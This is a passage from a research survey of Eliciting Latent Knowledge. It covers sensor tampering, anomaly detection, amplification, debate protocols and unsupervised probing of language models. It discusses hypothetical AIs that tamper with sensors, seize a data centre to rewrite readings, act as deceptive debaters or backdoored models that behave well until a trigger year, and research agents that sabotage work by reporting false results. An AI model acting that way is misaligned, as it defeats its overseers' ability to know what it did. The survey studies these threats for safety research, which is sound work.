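Developers could try to make tampering harder than the task by installing many redundant sensors and having other AI systems look for weaknesses in them. The sensors would only need to reveal anything suspicious in a recorded sequence of actions, and developers could reject every doubtful plan. But relying on ever more sensors is unstable, and Christiano also worries that if a "sensor reading" is whatever ends up in a data centre, an AI that takes over the data centre can rewrite it.

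**Detecting deliberate tampering.** Sensors that can't be defeated by accident are easier to build than sensors that can't be defeated at all. An AI would then have to tamper with them deliberately, and the part that proposes plans might have to distinguish tampering from honest work even if the predictor doesn't. This approach could fail because a planner might also find plans that work without representing why they work. An AI could also build a second agent to do the tampering, though that agent would also have to tamper deliberately.

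One approach is to require the AI to know what is going on. Researchers would define knowledge precisely, design methods that detect any tampering the AI knows about, and then check that the AI understands its situation well enough. A room with people in it has much more internal structure than the property of being prime, so a predictor with a detailed mechanical understanding of the room might never be in the position of someone who has only the Fermat test for primality. Christiano calls this approach a vague catch-all, but thinks it deserves attention because it would be so strange for an AI to tamper without knowing it.

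### What became of anomaly detection

ARC's main plan in 2022 was to bet that mechanisms can be told apart, and to look for the difference with mechanistic anomaly detection, which compares the cause of a new forecast with the usual cause. In a podcast interview with Filan (2023), ARC's Mark Xu linked the project to *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, a paper he co-wrote on making informal mathematical reasoning precise. ARC hoped that a formal account of such reasoning would yield a definition of a mechanistic anomaly.

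Even with a definition, false alarms would remain a problem. If a robber arrives with a new type of drill and the SmartVault stops him in a new way, the diamond is safe for an unusual reason. Half-finished tampering tends to look incoherent, and ARC's proposed remedy relies on this. If developers delete half of the actions in an honest plan, the predictor may forecast a stolen diamond, but all the cameras will show it missing. If they delete half of a plan to tamper with two cameras, one camera may show the diamond and the other an empty pedestal.

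A former ARC researcher likes the idea but doubts that it will be enough. If a robber attacks the cameras, carrying out only half of an honest defence leaves some of them compromised, which looks just like tampering. An AI could also hire people to tamper, and completing only half of the hiring steps might not produce an incoherent picture. He adds that nobody has worked out how ARC's explanations would help decide what to delete.

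ARC has since moved towards a problem it can state more exactly. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes how to estimate the chance of a catastrophic output too rare to turn up in random tests. For instance, a deceptive model might behave well until it detects that the year is 2032, and no amount of testing on today's inputs would show this. Hilton's team has tried several methods on small language models with one to four layers. According to 4o4 AI, a site that summarises AI research, ARC has focused since 2025 on making such estimates more efficiently than random sampling can.

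The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s 2026 account illustrates the reasoning with an example. The task is to estimate the average score of the numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion), where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 otherwise. Suppose that 520 of the first 1,000 numbers score +1, so the scores add up to 40. Sampling assumes that the remaining numbers are similar and gives an estimate of 0.04. A mechanistic estimate assumes that each remaining number is as likely to score +1 as −1 unless there is a reason to think otherwise, and gives 40/2³⁰, which is almost zero. ARC wants to treat neural networks in the same way, because a model that has behaved well on every input so far may have learned to behave well on those inputs in particular.

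According to the same account, studying a finished network would be hopeless in the worst case if its weights could be obfuscated beyond analysis. ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training and record each new piece of structure as it appears. ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind.

In *returning to arc*, Christiano describes the programme as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, to which he gives less than even odds. Training would need the second bet to hold to produce explanations for large networks. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 per cent, and expects that if the approach is going to fail, there is a good chance of finding out within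 6 to 12 months. He still believes explanations would help developers reward the right causes instead of the right appearances, but expects the main obstacle to be finding explanations at all.

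## What amplification and debate add, and where they stop

Amplification and debate improve the training labels by giving the human judge help from AI systems, so that the judge can recognise tampering that an unaided person would miss. The training data can then include cases where the direct translator is right and a simulator of an unaided person is wrong. Penalties on a reporter, by contrast, leave the labels unchanged and are meant to change which reporter training produces.

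### Answering a question in parts

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed amplification for questions that a person can't answer but can break into easier ones. A human H works with several copies of an AI called X:

1. H receives a question Q and thinks of a subquestion that would help.
2. A copy of X answers the subquestion. H asks another, and continues up to a fixed number.
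3. H combines the answers into an answer to Q.
4. X learns to give that answer directly, without the subquestions.
5. H and the improved X repeat the process with new questions.

To save human time, another model learns to imitate H and produces most of the training data. At first X answers at random, so it can learn only what H can answer alone. H then uses X's simple answers to produce slightly better ones, which X learns in turn. If all goes well, X ends up answering roughly as an exponentially large team of copies of H would.

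In the example of the hundred software vulnerabilities, an observer might have time to check only three. With amplification, the observer could ask ten copies of X to check ten vulnerabilities each, and each copy could have learned from a process that split its ten checks among further copies. The observer could then distinguish a break-in that exploits vulnerability 9 from no break-in.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested the method on five algorithmic tasks, with a short program in the role of H. In one task, a fixed rule sends each of 64 items to another, and the question is where an item ends up after the rule is applied up to 63 times. H can split 63 applications into 31, 31 and one. X learned all five tasks, with at worst a modest slowdown compared with training on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program per task, whereas ordinary training needed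 tens of millions of correct answers. Because a program did the splitting, the experiments don't show whether people can split up real questions.

In these tasks, facts enter X's answers only through "primitive questions", such as where the rule sends one item. H always gets the correct answer to a primitive question. In the SmartVault, "what does frame 12 show?" could be a primitive question, but "is the diamond on the pedestal?" could not, unless someone went to look. If the primitive questions cover only the footage and the actions, even perfect amplification can yield only what follows from these and from what people and their assistants already know.

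### Arguing before a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AIs to compete for a judge's approval:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the debate and picks the debater who said the most useful true things.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and training makes each try to win.

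Debate rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, each debater's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. After training, developers can use a debater's opening answer without holding the debate.

A short debate can settle a question that depends on many facts, because it follows only the line of argument on which the debaters disagree. Suppose Alice claims that there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. Bob asks how many lie in each half of the range. The true counts are 97 and 75, so if Alice's numbers add up to 173, at least one is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, and Alice splits it again. After ten rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

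Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to describe this power. Suppose the judge is a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning roughly that its running time stays manageable as questions get longer. Alone, it can answer the questions in the class P. If one AI gives it evidence to check, it can answer those in NP. With perfect debaters and a polynomial number of statements, it can answer everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

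They also tried a small version of debate on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Two programs saw the whole image, and one argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels to a judge, a neural network trained to recognise digits from a few pixels. With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4 per cent of the digits. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest debater won 88.9 per cent of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 per cent.

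At first, many images fit what the judge has seen, and each pixel rules some of them out. In the SmartVault, an honest debater could likewise rule out possibilities by pointing to vulnerability 9, and the judge would have to check only that one. Amplification finds the vulnerability only if H thinks to ask a subquestion that leads to it. Irving and colleagues consider the two methods closely related and suggest training the questioner in amplification to expose inconsistent answers, which would remove most of this difference.

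The debaters in the MNIST game could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't lie about them, a restriction Irving and colleagues consider essential. For example, a debate about whether a coin landed heads or tails isn't useful if the judge never sees the coin.

### When the judge's own picture of the world improves

In the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues assume that amplification and debate work as hoped, and ask whether that would be enough. Suppose honest AI assistants help people do science by proposing hypotheses, designing experiments and explaining the results. A human operator could then use newly discovered facts to tamper with the SmartVault, and label those cases correctly. A reporter that reasoned only with people's original concepts would get them wrong.

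*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* replies that training a predictor may be a more efficient way to gain knowledge than doing science. For example, training a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take far less computation than training an AI that can explain why each protein folds as it does. The paper's goal is a method that uses only slightly more computation than training the predictor. Within that limit, AI assistants may never explain to humans everything the predictor knows. A bad reporter could then reason as well as possible with the best human model achievable within the limit. It would match every label and still miss tampering that relied on knowledge the assistants hadn't explained.

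Developers might get around this by using gradient descent to improve the human model. The ELK report describes a speculative method for this called imitative generalization:

1. Consider the possible changes that people could make to their model of the world.
2. Train an AI to predict how people, with AI assistance, would forecast events after making each change.
3. Search for the change that leads to the best forecasts.

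For instance, the search might find a better account of transistors. People could add this to what they already know about cameras and diamonds, then recognise the tampering and label it.

But the model that forecasts best may not include the concept of a diamond. The search rewards good forecasts of the video, so it may replace familiar concepts with others that work better. People who adopted such a model could predict what the camera would show next, but it isn't clear how they could use it to tell whether anyone had stolen the diamond.

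Christiano and colleagues don't regard this as hopeless. They compare it to receiving the code of a simulation that contains our world, and a way to watch it run. Discovering that code through science might take tens of thousands of years, but working out which parts of it correspond to familiar objects might take only a few years. The researchers want to know how people would recognise the right correspondence for any model they received. That problem is ontology identification, and a naive search for the correspondence could again find a human simulator.

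ARC's report "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (ELK) concludes that debate, amplification and imitative generalization do not solve ELK, even if every other problem with these methods has a solution. ARC later explained that by "human simulator" it means a simulator of people at the end of a long process in which each AI helps them train the next. ARC accepts that such a simulator might be too slow or complex for training to find, or might answer every question correctly, but showing either would take a new argument.

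### Why equivalent worlds produce the same debates

A simple derivation shows the limit for debate. Let o be everything the judge can observe apart from the debate, let t be the transcript, and let J(o, t) be the probability that the judge picks the first debater. Suppose two worlds have the same o, but the diamond is safe in one and has been secretly stolen in the other.

Suppose the first debater follows strategy a and the second follows strategy b, where a strategy is a rule for what to say at each point. The first debater's chance of winning is

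u(a, b) = E[J(o, t)],

the average of J over the transcripts that a and b produce. The formula contains o and t but not the state of the diamond. Debaters may know which world they are in, but they can make the same statements in either. Every pair of strategies therefore has the same payoff in both worlds. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither debater gains by switching, so the two worlds also have the same equilibria.

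For example, suppose that each debater says either "safe" or "stolen", and that when they disagree, the judge chooses "safe" 90% of the time. The table gives the first debater's chance of winning.

| | Second says "safe" | Second says "stolen" |
|---|---|---|
| First says "safe" | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| First says "stolen" | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Saying "safe" is the better choice whatever the other debater says, even when both know about the theft. If the judge had no preference, every entry would be 0.5 and training would not favour the truth.

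*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses a similar judge in a formal model of two AI advisers. The judge sees only the question and the transcript, and almost always accepts an answer that both advisers settle on. Such a judge would nearly always believe two advisers who agreed that the diamond was safe.

Irving and colleagues recommend that the judge also reward debaters for admitting ignorance, provided they can show that the ignorance is justified. In the SmartVault, a debater might then win by arguing that the video doesn't settle whether the diamond is safe. This is better than a false answer, but the same argument would win just as often whether or not the diamond had been stolen, so it doesn't reveal which plans lead to a theft.

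The derivation becomes less strict if the judge also sees the SmartVault's actions, because these usually differ between the two worlds. Let o₁ and o₂ be the two sets of observations. The payoffs are then certain to match only if J(o₁, t) = J(o₂, t) for every transcript t, that is, if no argument would make the judge treat the two cases differently. If an argument leads the judge to notice vulnerability 9, the payoffs differ and debate can reward the truth. Debate can therefore tell apart some worlds that are equivalent only for the observer.

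How many observationally equivalent worlds debate can tell apart depends on the judge. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. A judge who is sure that the vault is secure might reject a correct argument about vulnerability 9.

### What escapes the limit

Sending someone into the vault adds a measurement that changes o. If the thief can't fake what the visitor finds, the two worlds no longer give the same evidence. The judge can do this after only some of the debates. Suppose a visit follows one debate in ten, and the judge always believes "safe" in the other nine. A debater who truthfully reports thefts then loses nine debates for each one it wins, so it gains overall only if a debate that ends in a visit counts more than nine times as much as one that doesn't. The debaters must also be unable to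 tell in advance which debates will end in a visit.

Evidence from inside the AI can also enlarge o, since the predictor's internal state differs depending on whether the diamond is safe or the predictor knows it was stolen. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater see the other's earlier activations. They expect this to make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. The debater who discovers a lie still has to convince the judge, who may not know what the activations mean. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of amplification in which the human and the AI assistants also oversee the model itself whenever the training target changes. If these overseers examine the model's activations, they too need a way to translate them into human terms, which is the problem ELK is meant to solve.

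J changes when the judge learns. A judge who learns a new fact about transistors may be able to follow an argument they couldn't follow before. A judge might also learn from past mistakes, for example when a stolen diamond turns up for sale and its owner reviews the old debates, but this doesn't help with a theft that is never discovered.

### Questioning copies separately

In court, lawyers can question witnesses separately to see whether their stories agree. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines cross-examination as questioning independent copies of a debater that can't communicate. Developers can easily do this with a language model by running it several times or deleting the earlier messages before asking the next question.

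The MNIST game shows how much a liar can gain by adjusting its story as the debate proceeds. In the results above, the liar had to name a false digit before anyone revealed a pixel. When it could instead win with any wrong digit the judge settled on, the honest debater's success rate fell from 88.9 to 74.4 per cent with six pixels, and from 85.2 to 59.7 per cent with four. Cross-examination makes it harder to change a story because each copy of the debater has to answer without knowing what the others have said.

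Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano had earlier shown that cross-examination extends the theoretical power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs may be exponentially long. As in the original theory, the debaters have unlimited computing power.

Cross-examination does not separate worlds with the same evidence, though. Suppose Alice knows about a hidden theft. Each copy of her can answer as an honest copy would if the diamond were safe. The answers fit together because they all describe one possible world, and they fit the video because that world would have produced it. The copies must agree on the details of the invented world, but they could do this without communicating if they all used the predictor's state as a random seed, like the reporters that give random answers. Cross-examination may therefore make lying require more computation, but it doesn't defeat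 a liar that has enough.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Even when the evidence settles a question, an honest debater may be unable to show that it does. Barnes and Christiano (2020) called this the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate it with a large number that is the product of two secret primes.

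Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the smaller integers into ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob can run the Rabin-Miller test, so he knows that at least one of her claims is false. To win, he has to say which one, but nobody knows an efficient way to find the factors. Alice can't find them either, so even she doesn't know which of her claims are false.

Letting Bob win just by claiming there is a flaw somewhere would not help, because he could claim the same about a sound argument. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, obfuscated arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments, and amplification has the same problem. In the SmartVault, a dishonest debater might defend a plan with thousands of claims about electronics, even though both debaters know the plan as a whole disables the camera.

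### Making honesty affordable

The 2023 protocol avoids the problem by requiring a complete argument. Alice writes out every step that led to her answer, Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if solving a problem takes T steps, an honest debater needs only about T log T steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with T.

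The result also extends to uncertain human judgements. For example, a researcher asks an AI to review studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. One debater, Alice, leaves out a study and estimates that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If the other debater, Bob, challenges her, several people assess the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to her estimate. This version also requires that small errors in these estimates not change the final answer too much. The number of human judgements needed grows with the square of the answer's sensitivity to these errors.

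The complete argument has to be one that people could check in full, given enough time. A very capable AI might reach correct conclusions for which no such argument exists.

Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol, lets Alice leave most of the argument unwritten. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the question into subclaims.
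3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. The protocol draws a set of true and false subclaims from them and works out what the set implies for the question.
4. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other.
5. Alice chooses a subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 for higher stakes.
6. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities.

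Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Suppose Alice makes 100 claims, exactly one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each a 1 per cent chance of being false. Whichever claim Alice picks is almost certainly true, so Bob's estimate is only 0.01 away from the truth, and Alice gains very little.

This makes things difficult for honest provers, because Bob can also cast a little doubt on every part of a sound argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require Alice's argument to be stable. An argument has stability ρ if making each subclaim wrong with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. For example, if 400 of 600 studies show that a drug works, about a quarter of those 400 would have to be wrong to overturn the claim that most studies show it works, so ρ is 4. A mathematical proof with 100 essential steps is much less stable.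 If each step has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and no two are ever wrong together, the proof always fails, so ρ is 100.

Suppose the debate has d rounds after the first. The theorem shows that an honest Alice with a stable argument, who can answer all her own subclaims, has an expected payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on nearly every question, whatever Bob does. Against any prover, some Bob can hold the average payoff to at most

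(share of questions that Alice answers correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is a small error that Bob can reduce by using more computation. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, honesty earns at least 0.0039, while a prover who is right 90 per cent of the time earns at most 0.0035 plus η. Bob's computation is only modestly greater than Alice's in theory, but the bound grows with 2³^q (two to the power 3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. For ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion. The theorem doesn't show that Bob would really need this much, but it gives little assurance for arguments that divide into many parts at once.

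An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. A version from July 2026 corrects the error.

### What counts as the truth in these theorems

The table compares the three protocols.

| Protocol | Honest side's computing power | Main condition | What settles the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | unlimited | perfect play | the judge |
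| Doubly-efficient debate | slightly more than solving the problem takes | a complete argument that people could check | human judgement or other outside feedback |
| Prover-estimator debate | not much more than the opponent's | a stable argument with subclaims that the prover can answer | human judgement |

These theorems cover only facts that the judge can check. Both papers by Brown-Cohen and colleagues represent human judgement as an oracle, a source that answers any question, and define the right answer to a larger question as whatever follows from the oracle's answers. In the 2023 paper, the oracle can also include camera and sensor readings. If neither the people nor the sensors detect a theft, the oracle's answers describe a safe diamond, and a debater who says "safe" counts as correct.

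Under their conditions, the theorems therefore guarantee the answer that people would reach after a very long and careful study of the evidence. That answer would be much better than the judgement of someone who has watched the video once, but an ideal human simulator would give the same answer. The 2023 paper leaves open what happens when the oracle answers some questions wrongly, and the 2025 paper lists systematic human error as a problem for future protocols.

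Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what developers would have to show before relying on debate. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research by reporting false results. The argument needs four claims: the agent has become good at debate, being good at debate makes it mostly honest, it stays honest in use, and the setting can tolerate some errors. Where a false result leaves no evidence that a judge could ever use, honest and dishonest answers earn equal payoffs, which counts against the second claim.

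### Experiments with human and AI judges

Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer and responds to the judge's questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three earlier sets of experiments with human and AI judges. When the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate than they were with a debate. When both the consultant and the judge were human, many of the judge's mistakes came from the consultant obscuring relevant evidence. An opposing debater has a reason to point out that evidence.

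*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies debate as a source of training rewards, which is closer to how debate was meant to be used. A weaker AI judge sees a problem, a stronger model's answer and a critic's argument, and decides whether to reward the answer. The paper cites a 2025 comparison of oversight methods across four games. For a given skill gap between overseer and AI, debate did best, but every method became less successful as the AI grew stronger.

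The benefit of debate may depend on who is judging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested whether debate moved judges in the right direction when they began with either a well-founded or a mistaken view. The contrast in the title calls for some caution because the AI judges were playing a part. They were instructed to hold an assigned view unless the debate offered strong enough reasons to change it. For some models, the debaters were also only slightly more capable than the judges. The questions were hard because they required specialist knowledge rather than long chains of reasoning.

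If the contrast holds, it matters because developers can't ask people to judge every debate. Irving and colleagues planned to train models to predict the human verdict in most of them. Debaters trained with a model that responds to debates differently from people would learn to win for different reasons. In any case, questions whose answers researchers already have can test a judge's knowledge and reasoning, but they can't show how debate would handle a fact that nobody can establish.

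### Extrapolating to ever better evaluators

Several entrants in ARC's contest proposed using the way judgements improve as evaluators get more time and help. Let H(1) be a person who watches the video once, H(2) a person with a day to study it, H(3) a person with AI assistants, and so on, until the judgements are correct. Developers can collect labels only from the first N evaluators. They would train a model on these labels and hope it generalises to the truth, or at least to an evaluator far beyond N.

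ARC objects that training may produce a model that simulates some H(M), an evaluator who is better than H(N) but still makes mistakes. Suppose H(1) has one month for research, H(2) has two, and so on, and the labels come from the first 12 evaluators. A model that simulates H(24) could get every case right that H(12) can label with confidence. If simulating H(24) is simpler and faster than translating directly, nothing in training favours translation. The SmartVault might then use a trick that would take people 40 years to discover, and the model would report that the diamond was safe.

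Developers could tag each label with its evaluator's number, n, and keep the early evaluators' mistakes in the data. No single H(M) would then fit all the labels, because the model would have to repeat H(3)'s mistakes when the tag is 3 and avoid them when the tag is 12. It would have to learn how judgements change with n, and developers could then ask it for the judgement at n = 480.

But the simplest way to learn this may be to model how the data came about. No evaluator in the project had 480 months, so a model that had learned how the data came about might treat the tag as a typing error and answer as whichever evaluator the typist probably meant. Evaluation-conditioned training faces a similar problem when it asks a model to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. The proposal also assumes that the judgements eventually become correct, but when the evidence fits several worlds equally well,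 that happens only if later evaluators can make observations that earlier ones could not.

Developers could do without evaluators by training in a simulated vault, where they decide what happens and so know every answer. ARC doubts that anyone could build simulations that are varied and realistic enough. If training also used real footage, the reporter might translate directly in the simulations and imitate people everywhere else. An AI could learn to produce more realistic simulations, but to know what was really happening inside them, developers would have to solve ELK for the simulator.

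## Experiments with consistency signals on language models

An experiment is relevant to the vault problem only if it includes cases where the truth differs from what a judge would believe. When the two match, high accuracy doesn't show which reporter training has produced. Researchers need to know the truth to score the results, so they can't use a theft that is hidden from everyone. They use questions with known answers and either plant a false belief or withhold the correct labels from the method they are testing. The two 2026 experiments with what-if questions had no such hidden facts, and neither did many of the best-known experiments with consistency.

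### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to read a model's knowledge from its activations without any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), works as follows:

1. Answer each question both ways, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the language model on both versions and record its activations.
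3. Subtract the average "yes" activation from every "yes" version and the average "no" activation from every "no" version, so that the last word no longer separates them.
4. Train a probe, a small classifier that turns a weighted sum of activations into a probability that the statement is true.

If p⁺ is the probability that the probe gives to the "yes" version and p⁻ the probability for the "no" version, the loss for one question is

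(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises the probe unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, covering tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. Its accuracy averaged 71.2 per cent across five models. Asking the models directly, with an adjustment that made them choose each answer equally often, gave 67.2 per cent. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7 per cent. The loss doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true", so Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading was more accurate.

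People can answer most of these questions, so the results are little evidence about hidden facts. Burns and colleagues came closer to testing this when they put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, because a model that imitates text may continue the pattern. The wrong answers had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. This shows that a probe can find the right answer when the model's output is wrong, but the prompt didn't contain anyone's belief about the question itself.

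### Probes that found Alice's opinion

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that the CCS loss does not single out knowledge. For any yes-or-no property h of the questions, with values 1 and 0, a probe that answers p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has zero loss, because the two probabilities always add up to one and one of them is always zero. The property could be whether a person watching the video would believe that the diamond is safe, so the human simulator also gets zero loss.

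A second theorem covers probes with an imperfect score. Suppose a probe gives a probability of 0.9 to the "yes" answer to a question and 0.2 to the "no" answer. Replacing each probability by one minus itself gives 0.1 and 0.8, which flips the probe's answer from "yes" to "no". The first term of the loss stays at 0.01. The second term falls from 0.04 to 0.01, but only because the original formula favours low probabilities for no good reason. Farquhar and colleagues correct this, and in their version the loss stays the same whichever answers are flipped.

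The theorems show that such probes exist, but they don't show whether training finds them or whether a probe this simple can represent them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They compared CCS with two standard methods that ignore consistency. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the data vary most, and k-means sorts the data into clusters.

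The first experiment added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt about a film review. CCS, PCA and k-means all did no better than chance at judging the reviews. PCA and k-means instead separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". Many of the CCS probes did the same, depending on their random starting values.

In the next experiment, the prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews with whom everyone agreed, then gave her opinion of the review. Her opinion was positive or negative at random, so it was often wrong. The probes trained without labels predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict whether the review was positive. A probe trained on correct labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations contained the right answer.

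In a third experiment, the prompt didn't include Alice's opinion of the text in question. It explained that she always gave the wrong topic for texts about companies because she disliked capitalism, and it included examples. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answers about companies while getting other topics right. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may not have been tracking Alice's beliefs. In the film reviews, a probe could get the same result by detecting whether her word matched the final word of the prompt. That explanation fits the third experiment less well, because Alice gave no answer there.

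They also found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than two independent methods with the same accuracy would. Since PCA does not use consistency, this agreement suggests that the consistency term contributed little to the earlier success of CCS. The probes seem to have found the most prominent feature, which on ordinary datasets was often the right answer.

Adding more consistency conditions might rule out "Banana" and "Shed", but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it would rule out other people's beliefs. Representing what various people believe would help a capable language model predict what they write, and each person's beliefs are roughly consistent too. Burns had suggested that a model contains only a few features that are consistent in this way, so developers could list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be many, including the views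 of political groups, cultures and famous people. Even if the list were short, developers would still have to choose from it without knowing the answers.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to repair CCS by sorting the activations into clusters and normalising each cluster separately, so that a prominent but irrelevant feature would have less effect. Later researchers tried this repair on harder tests and found that it did not change their conclusions.

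### Internal coherence maximisation

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, looked for consistency in a whole set of labels instead of in pairs of statements. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), starts with a pretrained model, one that has only learned to predict text. It searches for labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another. If xᵢ is an example, yᵢ its label and D the whole labelled set, the mutual predictability of the set is the sum over all examples of

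log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples).

The score of the set is U(D) = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions, where α is a constant. The contradictions are simple ones, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. Without the penalty for contradictions, the search could give every example the same label, which would make the labels very easy to predict.

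Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Give a few examples, usually eight, random labels.
2. Pick an example and give it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the labels that would resolve it and keep the ones with the best score.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls by Δ, keep it anyway with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T shrinks as the search continues.

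The last step lets the search recover from a bad start. With Wen and colleagues' settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61 per cent chance of being accepted at the first iteration and about a 2 per cent chance at the thousandth.

Wen and colleagues then trained the model on the labels it had found. The table compares the resulting accuracy, in per cent, with that from training on other labels.

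| Task | ICM | Correct labels | Human labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking school mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.0 | 78.1 | – | 67.0 |
| Spotting misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9 | 92.0 | – | 63.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 68.0 | – | 65.5 | 53.0 |
| Guessing a blogger's gender | 79.7 | 80.5 | – | – |

These tasks differ in how much they reveal about the vault problem. On Alpaca, the "truth" is the majority view of four people, so it can't differ from what people generally believe. On the blog task, five people judged pairs of posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and were right only about 60 per cent of the time, whereas ICM reached almost 80 per cent. This shows that the method can do better than the people who would otherwise supply the labels. But the prompt gave the model no reason to predict people's guesses, so the experiment doesn't show what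 happens when a human belief competes with the truth. TruthfulQA looks like a better test because many of its false answers are popular misconceptions, but a problem with the contradiction check, described below, makes the result hard to interpret.

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The model labelled 5,000 pairs of replies by which was more helpful, harmless and honest. Those labels were used to train a reward model, which scored the assistant's replies during reinforcement learning. On average, the assistant did about as well as one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. A different reward model scored the two assistants, so the comparison shows that ICM can replace ordinary human labels but doesn't test whether the assistant reports things its judges can't see.

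Wen and colleagues showed a limit of ICM by inventing a preference for poems that mention the sun. The model was told only to pick the better poem, and it did no better than chance at matching this preference. ICM can find only concepts that are already "salient" to the model, meaning that the model readily connects them with the task.

In the vault example, ICM could fail if people's beliefs are more salient to the model than the truth. Suppose ICM labels 1,000 clips by whether the diamond is safe, and 20 of them show hidden thefts. Suppose also that the model gives each label a probability of 0.99 if the labels follow what people would believe. If they follow the truth, it gives 0.99 for ordinary clips but only 0.6 for hidden thefts, because the labeller might not know about them. Mutual predictability (in natural logarithms) is then about −10 for the believed labels and −20 for the true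 ones, so the search favours the human simulator's answers. With other probabilities, the true labels could score higher. The contradiction check does not change either result, because people's beliefs about the clips need not contradict one another.

*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used ICM to predict how different groups would answer survey questions. On GlobalOpinionQA, a set of questions about opinions in different countries, predictions were 71.7 per cent accurate with examples labelled by ICM and 71.2 per cent accurate with examples showing people's real answers. Predictions improved substantially for Turkey and Jordan, showed no significant gain for Nigeria and Russia, and became worse for Brazil. ICM readily finds opinions, which is useful for surveys, but it means that a coherent set of labels may describe what some group believes rather than what is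 true.

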